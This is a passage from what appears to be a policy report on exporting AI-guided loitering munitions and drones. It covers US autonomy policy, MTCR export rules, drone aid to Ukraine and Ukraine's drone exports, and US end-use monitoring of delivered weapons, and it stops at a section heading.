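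The directive may have changed by now. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and the last confirmed version dates from January 2023.

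The revision seems more likely to relax the directive than to tighten it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and an order implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to ask whether the short deadline left time to analyse the risks to American troops. The CSIS paper argues for a wider definition that would count software as a weapon system in itself if it combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Pentagon adopted that definition and kept the export paragraph, the directive would also cover targeting software sold on its own, which would close one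 gap in the present rules.

### A missile rule that small munitions never met

The export rules that Washington has publicly loosened come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its founders wanted to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so it classifies weapons mainly by range and payload. A drone falls into Category I, the stricter class, if it can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The presumption has always allowed exceptions, and Britain and France both fly American Reapers. Category II includes drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres with a lighter payload, and governments decide on those exports case by case.

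The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Taiwan With Attack Drones* gives the Switchblade's range as 30 kilometres and its payload as 3.7 pounds. Beside some of the other drones in this trade, it is tiny:

| Drone | Range | Payload or warhead | Class under the MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Well over 1,000 km | About 1,700 kg | Category I |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Over 300 km | About 150 kg | Category II |
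| Harop | 200–1,000 km | 16–23 kg | Category II in its longer-range form |
| Altius 600M-V | Up to 160 km | A few kilograms | Below both range thresholds |
| Switchblade 300 | 30 km | 1.7 kg | Below both range thresholds |

A Switchblade would need ten times the range and about 300 times the payload to reach Category I. The Altius's maximum range is only about half the 300-kilometre threshold. Its range with a warhead may be much shorter, since O'Connor and colleagues give a figure of up to 40 kilometres. Loosening the MTCR therefore made no difference to either sale. The regime had also never restrained the weapons that matter most for human control, because a munition that chooses its own target can be very small. The Harpy could choose its own target, and its warhead weighed 32 kilograms or less.

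The United States has changed its reading of the MTCR guidelines in three steps. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more flexibility for Category I exports, except for production facilities and production technology. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The MTCR doesn't cover crewed aircraft, so this nearly removes American exports of large drones from the regime. The other 34 members did not agree to the change, and the text of the guidelines stayed the same.

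Reuters reported that the new reading of the MTCR could open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. Washington can still refuse sales for reasons unrelated to the MTCR. As of September 2025, it was still not giving or selling large drones to Ukraine, for fear that Russia would get hold of the technology.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an earlier State Department policy, from 2015, allowed sales of sensitive drones only through the government programme. It required buyers to use them for national self-defence and not for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The published conditions don't include a rule on how much of a strike a person must control.

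### Faster reviews

The wider effort to speed up arms sales covers small munitions because it applies to the release review for every government sale. In Executive Order 14268, signed in April 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon and the State Department to make sales more transparent and consolidate release approvals. The America First Arms Transfer Strategy of February 2026 extended this effort and tied foreign sales to the growth of American arms production.

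By May 2026 the Pentagon had completed 26 of the 33 changes in its reform plan, and officials told GAO they expected to finish by November. Many of the changes seem overdue. Each service has its own database, so an army officer may have to ask a navy officer about the policy on a navy component. Six of ten organisations surveyed had missed deadlines. The navy estimated that it was short 126 full-time staff for this work, while the number of cases was rising. Officials described the system to GAO as "hydra-headed", and nobody has overall authority over it.

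State Department officials warned, though, that rushing the reviews could be dangerous because it is hard to do without making them less thorough. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, staff finished in weeks some reviews that would normally have taken a year, but they relied on overtime and put other work aside. Pentagon officials told GAO that most cases go through without delay, and some estimated that first-stage delays affect fewer than a tenth of requests, usually when the technology is new. Those cases are also the most likely to involve a new kind of autonomy, so speeding up their reviews is a bad way to save time.

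Slow reviews are only one cause of slow deliveries. Taiwan has been waiting since 2017 for a glide bomb that may arrive in 2027 or 2028. Its new howitzers are late because of production delays in the United States. The Altius took 14 months because Anduril had an efficient production line, which probably helped more than any change to the paperwork could have.

Morgan argues in *Harnessing Innovation*, a paper for Carnegie Mellon University, that the government sales programme was built around equipment the Pentagon itself buys through established programmes, and that newer commercial technology often can't be sold through it. Partners then go without the technology or buy from someone else. Morgan wants offices in each military service to handle such products, and faster licences for direct commercial sales. The offices would keep the government as the seller, but faster licences would move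 more sales to companies, and Congress and the public would probably learn less about each sale.

### Do refused buyers turn to China?

Washington's main public argument for looser drone rules is that buyers it refuses will go to a rival. Kuramitsu reports that an American official told Reuters the 2025 change would make the United States "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Türkiye and China. *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*, by former Pentagon officials Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, makes the case at more length. It lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq as American partners that bought Chinese drones, many of them after repeated refusals from Washington.

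The argument holds up well for the 2010s. Refusal delayed these governments by a few years at most, and it deprived Washington of whatever influence it would have had by supplying parts, munitions and training.

The record since 2020 gives less support to the view that the MTCR was the main obstacle to American drone sales. If it had been, sales should have picked up after Washington relaxed its reading of the regime that year. By Drone Wars UK's count, the number of states with armed medium-altitude drones more than doubled over the next three years, but most of the newcomers bought from Türkiye. The looser reading didn't get Reapers to the UAE either, because the Biden administration paused that sale.

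Chinese drone exporters have lost market share in recent years, mainly to a Turkish competitor, while the United States sold very few armed drones to new customers. Only seven of the 28 new operators in the past five years got their drones from anyone other than Türkiye. China still leads in Africa, but its early Gulf customers were dissatisfied, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019.

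Easier American sales are unlikely to win most buyers back from Türkiye, because of price. Qatar's MQ-9Bs work out at close to $250 million each, including weapons and support, and Croatia's TB2s at around $16 million each on the same basis. The MQ-9B is a far more capable aircraft, but a country that can just about afford six TB2s can't afford a single MQ-9B at Qatar's price.

Dent and Rumley also write that China, Türkiye and others "have had no such scruples" about the MTCR, which is only partly fair. Türkiye belongs to the regime, and the TB2's payload is less than a third of the Category I threshold, so the presumption of denial never applied to its sale. China is not a member, and the maker of the Wing Loong II, one of China's main export models, advertises a payload of 480 kilograms, just under the threshold. The larger Turkish Akıncı, which Saudi Arabia is buying, better supports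 their claim.

The opposite worry is that easier American sales would add drones without reducing rivals' sales. Gulf purchases give this some support. The UAE bought Chinese drones, then Turkish TB2s, and still wants American MQ-9 Reapers. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese drones, signed for the Turkish Akıncı with plans to build much of it at home, and then asked for more than 100 MQ-9s. Rich buyers like these seem to use several suppliers, perhaps so that no single one can cut them off. If Washington approves the Saudi request, the MQ-9s will add to the Akıncıs unless Riyadh cancels the Akıncı contract, which also brings it jobs and know-how.

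These are only a few cases, and nobody can observe what Saudi Arabia would have bought under different American rules. Still, the evidence suggests that selling to a state that will get armed drones anyway can give Washington some influence over how it uses them, because an MQ-9 fleet needs American parts for decades. That is a narrower claim than the one officials make, and there is much less evidence that such sales reduce Chinese or Turkish ones. Dent and Rumley themselves write that competing with China on drone sales "is not, in itself, a strategy", and they want strict non-proliferation terms and oversight alongside the looser rules. When the administration announced the change in September 2025, it had not made clear which drones it would sell or to whom.

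## AI-guided drones as aid to Ukraine, and Ukraine as an exporter

Ukraine received its first American Switchblade loitering munitions within two months of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Taiwan, which bought the same weapon through the ordinary sales programme, had only 66 of them some 15 months after Congress received notice of the deal. Emergency aid let donors skip much of the usual wait. The United States and Germany went on to pay for thousands of drones and guidance kits, many with software designed to complete an attack if jamming cuts the radio link. Some performed badly. Ukraine has since built a large drone industry and begun to sell drones abroad, including to the US Army.

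### Switchblade and Phoenix Ghost

American drones have reached Ukraine mainly by two legal routes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). Presidential drawdown lets the president transfer weapons from American stocks immediately in an "unforeseen emergency". Congress normally caps these transfers at $100 million a year, but raised the cap to $11 billion for fiscal 2022 and $14.5 billion for fiscal 2023. Under the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative (USAI), the Pentagon orders weapons from manufacturers, which takes longer. By August 2026, USAI deliveries were worth 57.3 per cent of the money Congress had appropriated for the programme since fiscal 2022.

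In the first months of the war, the United States sent Ukraine 700 Switchblade 300s, 10 larger Switchblade 600s and 121 Phoenix Ghosts, according to Shephard's *Loitering munitions in Ukraine*. The first reported Switchblade strike was on May 6, 2022, near Kharkiv.

The Phoenix Ghost, made by the Californian company AEVEX Aerospace, was almost unknown when the Pentagon announced it in April 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said development had begun well before the invasion, since nobody could have built 120 of the drones in two months. By September the United States had sent about 700, yet 19FortyFive, citing a report by Insider, noted that there was very little footage of them in action. According to TWZ, AEVEX got permission to discuss the weapon only in October 2024. The name "Phoenix Ghost" then turned out to cover a family of drones. DefenseScoop's *A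 final rundown of the drones committed to Ukraine* (2025) lists three of them, with ranges from about 120 kilometres for the Atlas to up to 1,150 kilometres for the Disruptor.

Later batches used both routes. One package that included Phoenix Ghosts took $175 million in equipment from stocks and $95 million from USAI, according to DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. Responsible Statecraft's running list of aid packages (2022) shows more Phoenix Ghosts and Switchblades in a USAI package of July 2023. By December 19, 2024, the Pentagon had awarded USAI contracts worth $581 million for the Phoenix Ghost and $102 million for the Switchblade, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Ukraine Security Assistance* (2024). The total number of drones is harder to establish. The Pentagon's *Ukraine Fact Sheet 7 June* gives quantities for some other equipment but not for either loitering munition.

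The Switchblade has a poor reputation in Ukraine. DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025), which draws on The Economist, prices the Switchblade 300 at $60,000–80,000 and the 600 at $100,000–175,000. Yuriy Borovyk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that Switchblades glitched under Russian jamming and did minimal damage. According to The National Interest's *Switchblade*, Ukrainian troops valued the weapon at first but used it less as Russian electronic warfare improved. In April 2023, the US Army decided to stop buying Switchblade 300s. In June 2024, the Pentagon notified Congress of the sale of 720 to Taiwan.

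A Switchblade costs 150 to 200 times as much as a $400 first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through a camera in its nose. The Switchblade would have had to be far more reliable to be worth buying, and there is no sign that it was. The price comparison is a little unfair to it, though, since IISS reports that Ukrainian pilots of cheap FPV drones regularly complain of low hit rates, small warheads and jamming.

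The Phoenix Ghost was the more expensive of the two American programmes, but outsiders can say less about how well it worked because so few of its strikes are on record. The lack of records doesn't show that it failed, since a secret weapon can be effective without appearing in videos.

### Finishing an attack after the link fails

Jamming is the main reason AI guidance spread in this war. It made even advanced Western weapons that rely on satellite guidance largely ineffective near the front, and both armies also jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. One response is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. Another is to have software steer the drone during the last part of its flight.

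With this kind of terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on video, often one that a reconnaissance crew has found. The software then tracks the target from frame to frame and completes the attack if a jammer cuts the link. Helsing, a German company, has supplied thousands of attack drones to Ukraine. Simon Brünjes of Helsing said at a media day in Munich that no electronic countermeasure can break a lock once it is set, according to a Ukrinform report relayed by Odessa Journal. The company also knows of cases in which its software captured and hit a target after the video link was lost, according to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*.

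People still decide whether to launch, where to fly and what to hit. But if the pilot of a Helsing HX-2 locks it onto a target a kilometre away and the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack for the last 16 seconds or so, assuming the drone flies at its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour. Locking on from farther away would lengthen that period, and makers have an incentive to offer this because the drone could then also attack through a wider belt of jamming.

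Software does more in the HX-2 than in this basic sequence. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Black told DW, in *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), that his crew normally flies to targets found by reconnaissance pilots, but that the drone can also identify targets itself. Once the pilot confirms the target, the drone continues autonomously. A human therefore approves the target, but that approval is only as reliable as the video is clear. Black added that the software can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. If it can't recognise a burnt-out truck, it presumably can't recognise soldiers trying to surrender beside an intact one. That judgement also rests with the pilot, who can make it only while the link holds.

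A few systems reportedly attack without any human approval, including Ukraine's GOGOL-M and ten quadcopters that a Ukrainian manufacturer says were sent towards Russian lines near Bakhmut, but there is little evidence for these reports. AEVEX makes a similar-sounding claim that its loitering munitions can "make decisions, and complete missions without direct intervention", but it does so when describing how they fly and navigate by landmarks. Ukrainian officials think autonomous swarms are unlikely to arrive soon, because neither the software nor the hardware is ready.

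### The Helsing drones

Germany has paid for the largest known deliveries of complete AI-guided drones. Helsing, founded in 2021, agreed in 2024 to provide 4,000 HF-1s, a simple model that it produced with the Ukrainian firm Terminal Autonomy. In early 2025 it announced another 6,000 drones, these of its own HX-2 design. Because Helsing's supply contract is with Ukraine's armed forces, the arrangement is legally closer to a commercial sale than to a gift from army stocks. Germany's influence comes from funding the drones and presumably from licensing their export.

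Helsing says it delivered 1,950 HF-1 drones to Ukraine. Kyiv Post, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that about 40 per cent of them were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to a German defence ministry presentation prepared in November 2025. That would be nearly 800 drones. Ukrainian critics had called the model expensive and ineffective, and the parties were converting the rest of the order to HX-2s. Helsing replied that the contract had always provided for the switch.

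The same presentation reported worse results for the HX-2, with only a quarter of the drones taking off in front-line tests. It also said that both Helsing models lacked the components for the three AI functions they were supposed to have (mid-flight guidance, terminal guidance and visual target acquisition). If that is right, Germany paid for AI-enabled weapons and Ukraine received ordinary ones. Helsing rejected many of the findings, including the high failure rate at launch, and the ministry said that its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) relays the claim that Kyiv had put further orders on hold. Helsing disputed this too, telling The Defense Post that Ukraine's army had ordered more than 1,000 drones (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone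 Orders*). That is well short of the 6,000 in the announcement, though the two figures may not cover the same contracts.

A second leak concerned accuracy. The HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry and described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of the German newspaper's reporting. The causes of the misses were mostly technical and had little to do with Russian air defences. They included unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls so rigid that pilots had to make risky manoeuvres. Helsing replied that the HX-2 had achieved a hit rate close to 100 per cent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

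Both results may be accurate. Fourteen attacks are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely, and a weapon with a true rate anywhere between about 13 and 65 per cent could easily have produced this result. Trials take place on ranges where nobody shoots at the crew and company engineers are probably nearby. Helsing also reported a "100% strike rate" in Portugal in autumn 2026, with satellite navigation jammed, but the weak point described in the Ukrainian document was the video, which depends on the radio link.

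The record has improved since. DW's reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk whose HX-2 failed to start, then had trouble connecting to its ground station, and then had to abort its mission under low cloud. On its next outing, the crew hit a truck. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said that the HF-1 had also done poorly at first, but that after the company made changes it hit more than half of its targets in that area. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said that by October 2026 Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year and demand was growing. The source said that crews liked the drone because it doesn't rely on Starlink satellite links, which Russia was jamming around Donetsk. An industry source has an interest in saying this, and Helsing didn't answer DW's question about the current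 hit rate. Still, Ukrainian units probably wouldn't keep flying the drone if it usually failed to launch.

### A computer for cheap drones

Unlike Helsing, which sells a whole aircraft, the American-German software company Auterion sells Skynode, a small computer with guidance software that manufacturers can fit to existing drones. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 of these "strike kits" for Ukraine for about $50 million, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* reports that the order was part of American security assistance. It probably went through the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative (USAI), since it was a new contract with industry. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told the Financial Times that the order was ten times the size of the previous one, according to Militarnyi's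 *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*.

The kits average about $1,500 each, nearly four times the price of the cheapest Ukrainian attack drones. Even so, a $400 drone with a $1,500 kit would cost about a fortieth as much as a Switchblade 300 at the top of its price range. If the guidance works, the kits are a much cheaper way to get a weapon that resists jamming. They also put AI into far more aircraft than Helsing's contracts do.

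Meier promised delivery by the end of 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation that all 33,000 arrived, or of how often drones carrying them hit their targets. RBC-Ukraine describes the kits as meant mainly for interceptors, the small drones that ram incoming Shaheds, but the name "strike kit" suggests attacks on the ground. The purpose matters for human control because an interceptor that locks onto the wrong object over open country is likely to be wasted, while an attack drone that locks onto the wrong object may kill someone.

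Auterion has since found other customers in the same war. It is reportedly providing terminal guidance for 50,000 Shrike drones made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, in a $100 million deal, according to the French technology site Developpez.com's *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*. Germany is financing a further order of more than 5,000 long-range strike drones, worth around €300 million. The Ukrainian firm Airlogix supplies the airframes, Auterion supplies the software, and the partners assemble the drones near Munich, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). They should finish by mid-2027. One of the two models can fly 1,500 kilometres, so German aid now includes drones that could reach far into Russia.

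### What the makers get back

Ukraine gives manufacturers information about how their drones perform in return for some of this aid. Black's crew has a support chat with Helsing, and company representatives visit to investigate faults that the soldiers prefer not to describe publicly. According to Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, Helsing updates its Altra software every week to correct errors found in use. Sheremet told Bloomberg that Altra still had problems but was working really well. IISS notes that other Western manufacturers have also used the war to test their drones in combat and incorporate Ukrainian feedback.

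Engineers can use flight logs to find where a drone lost its link or strayed off course, then fix its radios and navigation. Video is more valuable for the AI. When the software loses a truck behind smoke or mistakes a shed for a vehicle, engineers can label the footage correctly, retrain the software on it and send the new version to every drone of that type. A company that can't do this in a war has to rely on test ranges, simulation and old footage, which are poor substitutes for facing an enemy who changes the jamming every few days.

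The Ukrainian state has far more data than any one supplier. Its Delta system, which soldiers can open in a web browser, combines reports from the front, satellite images and live video from reconnaissance drones. Some of this information comes from friendly governments.

Much less is public about the terms on which data leave Ukraine. It isn't clear whether the footage from an HX-2 belongs to Ukraine or to Helsing, or whether Helsing may use it to improve drones for other armies. The company hardly needs to own the footage, because software trained on it stays improved even if engineers delete every file, and the next customer gets the benefit. Ukraine could ask for payment, a say over who buys the improved software, or access to it, but it would have to do so before handing over the data, when its urgent need for the next update weakens its bargaining position.

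Foreign governments also learn from Ukraine's soldiers. Under the export agreements that Ukraine has been signing since 2026, its officers will advise partner countries and provide analysis. The published outline of those agreements doesn't mention access to footage or flight data, although the full texts may.

### From recipient to supplier

Ukraine has become less dependent on aid as its industry has grown. In January 2026 its officials said it was producing more than half of its own weapons and put the industry's capacity for the year at $55 billion. American aid had become smaller and less certain. The Pentagon briefly paused deliveries twice in 2025, and the cap on drawdowns is back at $100 million a year. Ukraine restricted arms exports during the war but has now removed barriers to selling weapons its own forces don't need.

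Ukraine's government approved a new weapons export procedure around the start of July 2026. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov called it the first transparent mechanism for exporting Ukrainian weapons, according to the Centre for Journalistic Investigations, a Ukrainian outlet (*Экспорт оружия*, 2026). Countries that have signed an intergovernmental agreement known as a Drone Deal can use the procedure to buy weapons and technology and to work directly with Ukrainian manufacturers.

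Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council set out the terms of its drone agreements in *Drone Deal* on July 2. Each agreement lasts ten years and covers expert advice, exports, production in the partner's country, and special projects such as cyber security and satellites. A fast track cuts the review of an export application from 90 days to 30, unless the product is on a list of critical goods. By then Ukraine had signed six agreements, and more than 20 other states were considering one. *Drone Deal* contains no condition on human control and no rule on onward transfer. Ukraine may well impose such rules in individual licences, as other exporters do, but so far it has mostly advertised fast export approval.

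Ukrainian officials tend to announce every stage of these negotiations, which makes it easy to overestimate how much has been agreed. The published steps with four partners differ a good deal:

| Partner | Date in 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | May 28 | A declaration that opens the way to a Drone Deal |
| Finland | June 9 | Talks on preparing one |
| Latvia | June 9 | A signed Drone Deal |
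| United States | July | A statement of intent on drone cooperation |
| United States | September | A US Army contract for Ukrainian reconnaissance drones |

The American statement of intent creates the first formal framework for the two countries to cooperate on military drones, Alex Raufoglu reported in *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*. It is a step toward Ukraine exporting combat drones to the United States for testing, and possibly toward joint production. The September contract is firmer but small, paying the manufacturer Skyeton $10.64 million for Raybird reconnaissance drones and related services, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Awards $10.64 Million Contract for Ukrainian Raybird Drones* (2026). The trade is still very lopsided, since the United States committed more than $68 billion in military aid to Ukraine between 2022 and mid-2026.

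Less is known about the Gulf. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Ukraine agrees to export drones to US for Pentagon plan, source says* that Ukraine had already signed drone deals with Middle Eastern as well as European states by July. Gulf governments are the obvious customers, since Iran has fired Shaheds at targets in the region and Ukraine has the most experience shooting them down. However, the council's outline does not name the six signatories, and under a ten-year framework a buyer still has to sign a contract with a manufacturer and Ukraine has to approve the export.

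### Self-defence, and the sales that follow

The case for sending these weapons quickly is strong. Russia had invaded, and Ukraine had a right to defend itself and to accept help. During a year-long review of a drone's software, Ukrainian crews would have flown drones that any jammer could bring down, or fought without drones. With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, which at the front is usually a military vehicle in an area that most civilians have left. Anyone who wanted to withhold the technology would have had to argue that the later risks outweighed these reasons for sending it.

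Moving quickly also caused problems, mostly for Ukrainian soldiers, who were left in the field with a catapult that didn't work. Ukraine concluded that it needed more checks, and now requires foreign and domestic drones to pass formal testing and certification before they enter service. This suggests that a country fighting for survival can still scrutinize its weapons, at least to see whether they work. It is not clear whether the certification also examines how the software chooses between targets.

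Selling the same products elsewhere raises a harder problem. AEVEX, little known before 2022, has become the second-largest supplier of loitering munitions in the United States, according to Shephard's *August drone digest*. Ukraine's council offers partners the export of "battle-tested" solutions. That is a fair claim about jamming, because no test range can match the front in Donetsk, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of civilians. Software trained on thousands of videos of Russian trucks on empty roads has had little training on market towns full of delivery vans, where a buyer may well intend to use it.

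Germany has been more cautious about buying AI-guided drones for its own army than about funding them for Ukraine's. The HX-2 and a rival drone, the Virtus, passed live-fire trials in Germany in 2026, and the procurement office planned the first deliveries before the end of the year, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). But Germany's firm orders so far cover only the qualification phase, according to *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026). By then, Germany had been funding the HX-2 for combat in Ukraine for more than a year. The difference is defensible because Germany isn't under attack and can wait.

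Most of Ukraine's prospective customers can also wait, which makes the 30-day review difficult to justify on grounds of self-defence. There is a respectable commercial reason for it, because exports could pay for drones that Ukraine needs at home. But a state that signs a ten-year agreement in peacetime has time to ask what the software was trained on and whether an operator must confirm each target, and Ukraine has time to set conditions. The 30-day review is easier to justify for interceptors sold to a Gulf state under Iranian attack, because the buyer's need is urgent, the target has nobody on board, and the main danger to civilians is from falling debris.

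## How the United States monitors weapons after delivery

After delivery, American officials check whether recipients are keeping their promises about how they use, secure and transfer the weapons, and they do this more systematically than most other exporters. They can often establish whether a Switchblade drone is still in storage, but their checks aren't designed to determine what software it runs or whether its crew must approve each target.

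### Two programmes for two kinds of transfer

The Arms Export Control Act is the legal basis for both American monitoring programmes. Congress amended it in 1996 to require monitoring that provides, as far as practicable, reasonable assurance that recipients comply with American conditions, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025). Under the law, as GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes it, a country that substantially violates those conditions is ineligible for more arms until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't recur.

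Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives away. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs it for the Pentagon. The inspectors are officials at American embassies who also manage arms sales and deal with the host country's armed forces. Their contacts in those forces get them into depots but can also make them reluctant to report problems. One Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship.

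Under Blue Lantern, the State Department checks direct commercial sales before and after it grants a licence, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress. Embassy staff typically contact or visit the foreign buyer or its shipping agent to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods and, after delivery, still has them. The department picks transactions that look risky, so its results are a poor guide to commercial exports in general. If the United States speeds up commercial licensing, as some reformers want, more drones will probably fall under Blue Lantern and fewer under Golden Sentry.

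### A quarterly glance or a yearly count

Most weapons under Golden Sentry get routine monitoring, which requires embassy staff to observe at least one American item, or group of items, in the host country each quarter. Staff get no funding for this and may use any readily available source of information. Staff in Greece told GAO that they might complete a check after seeing American equipment in a military parade. After each check, staff fill in a form on what they saw, whether the recipient was using it as intended and whether they had trouble getting access. In one country, more than 480,000 items are under routine monitoring. The embassy there has one funded post for all monitoring, and enhanced monitoring takes priority.

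Enhanced monitoring applies to weapons that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Embassy staff must record each item by serial number, normally within 90 days of its arrival, then see each one every year and assess the storage site. The buyer accepts this in the sale agreement, where DSCA's standard wording from 2007 requires the buyer to permit inspections and inventories on request, unless the two governments have agreed on another method.

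The Switchblade, which the Pentagon formally calls the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS), has been subject to enhanced monitoring since 2019 under DSCA's *Mandatory Enhanced End-Use Monitoring (EEUM) for Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System*. Every government sale of Switchblades must also include a standard note on storage and accountability, DSCA's *LMAMS Switchblade Missile Enhanced End Use Monitoring, Physical Security and Accountability Plan*. The note requires "Category I protection", a Pentagon storage standard unrelated to Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Taiwan's Switchblades should therefore be counted every year.

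Other American loitering munitions may not get the enhanced monitoring that the Switchblade does. In January 2024, the Pentagon's list of items requiring it had 19 entries, including Tomahawk missiles and drones in Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but neither the Altius nor the Phoenix Ghost. The Phoenix Ghosts sent to Ukraine therefore seem to have had only routine monitoring. The list had grown to 21 types by June 2026, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) appears to have moved it to a website that only holders of a Pentagon access card can open. DSCA can also require enhanced monitoring for a single sale, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the more than 1,800 Altius munitions that Taiwan has ordered will get the same checks as its smaller Switchblades.

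DSCA's *SAMM E-Change 849*, a revision of the agency's manual, clarified the criteria for enhanced monitoring, which focus on critical programme information (the technical secrets the Pentagon most wants to protect), built-in cryptography and a high threat of diversion. Targeting software could qualify as critical programme information, but the ability to attack without an operator's approval does not seem to be a criterion in itself.

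### Counting Switchblades in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine made monitoring much harder. Inspections stopped when American embassy staff left Kyiv in February 2022, just as thousands of monitored weapons began to arrive. From July, American officials counted some of them at transport hubs in a neighbouring country. In December, DSCA changed its rules so that a country at war could count the weapons itself and report the results. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners for this work, and none were at the front.

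The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) has audited this monitoring several times. Its *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) checked for inventories of 303 items in two samples from the monitoring database and found that 63 per cent of the items were overdue for inventory on April 1, 2023. Two months later, overdue items made up $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in monitored equipment that Ukraine had received.

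An overdue item was not necessarily missing, and the auditors did not investigate whether anyone had diverted weapons. The Pentagon's policy office objected to the audit's conclusions, arguing that perfectly accurate, real-time inventories were impractical in a war and that Ukraine could reasonably be considered compliant. The point about inventories is hard to dispute, but the claim of compliance relied on some of the same incomplete records.

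Switchblades were among the monitored items. Ukraine had received 750 by June 2023, according to New York Times figures in The Daily Signal's *US Improperly Tracks Nearly $2 Billion in Weapons for Ukraine*. In the auditors' sample of 174 recent arrivals, American or Ukrainian personnel had inventoried 35 Switchblades, more than any other type. The audit doesn't give the number of Switchblades in the sample, so the share inventoried can't be calculated.

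Expended munitions caused much of the backlog. At first, Ukraine reported how many it had fired but not their serial numbers. American officials needed the serial number to remove an item from the active list, so thousands of munitions that had already exploded remained listed as active and overdue. Ukraine later began to send quarterly reports with serial numbers. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) includes a table, based on one of these reports, that lists Switchblade 300s under "Loss – Expended in Combat" with the quantity blacked out.

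The share of overdue items fell from 60 per cent in June 2023 to 12 per cent in May 2024. Some of that improvement came from removing used and destroyed weapons from the active list rather than from inspecting more weapons. Ukraine had also mistakenly listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended, and they later turned up in its stores. Weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine were harder to track, and 30 per cent of them had no inventory data.

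Ukraine reports lost and destroyed weapons separately from those it fires. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that the reports that gave the date of the loss took an average of 301 days to complete, about ten times the limit in DSCA's manual. The auditors wanted US European Command, which oversees the monitoring in Ukraine, to review the reports for signs that Russia might have captured equipment. The command disagreed, saying this would change the programme and need DSCA's approval.

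As of mid-2026, European Command reported no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused American weapons in Ukraine. This is reassuring about smuggling, but the Pentagon does not count battlefield capture as illicit diversion. Ukraine has agreed to report captures. For software, capture may matter more than smuggling, because a Russian laboratory that takes apart a Switchblade may learn how to jam or copy it, while a gang that steals one gets a single munition.

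In Israel, by contrast, the share of items subject to enhanced monitoring for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza to 44 per cent in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. But Ukraine was also at war when its record improved, so how much attention officials give to monitoring probably matters too.

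### After a suspected violation

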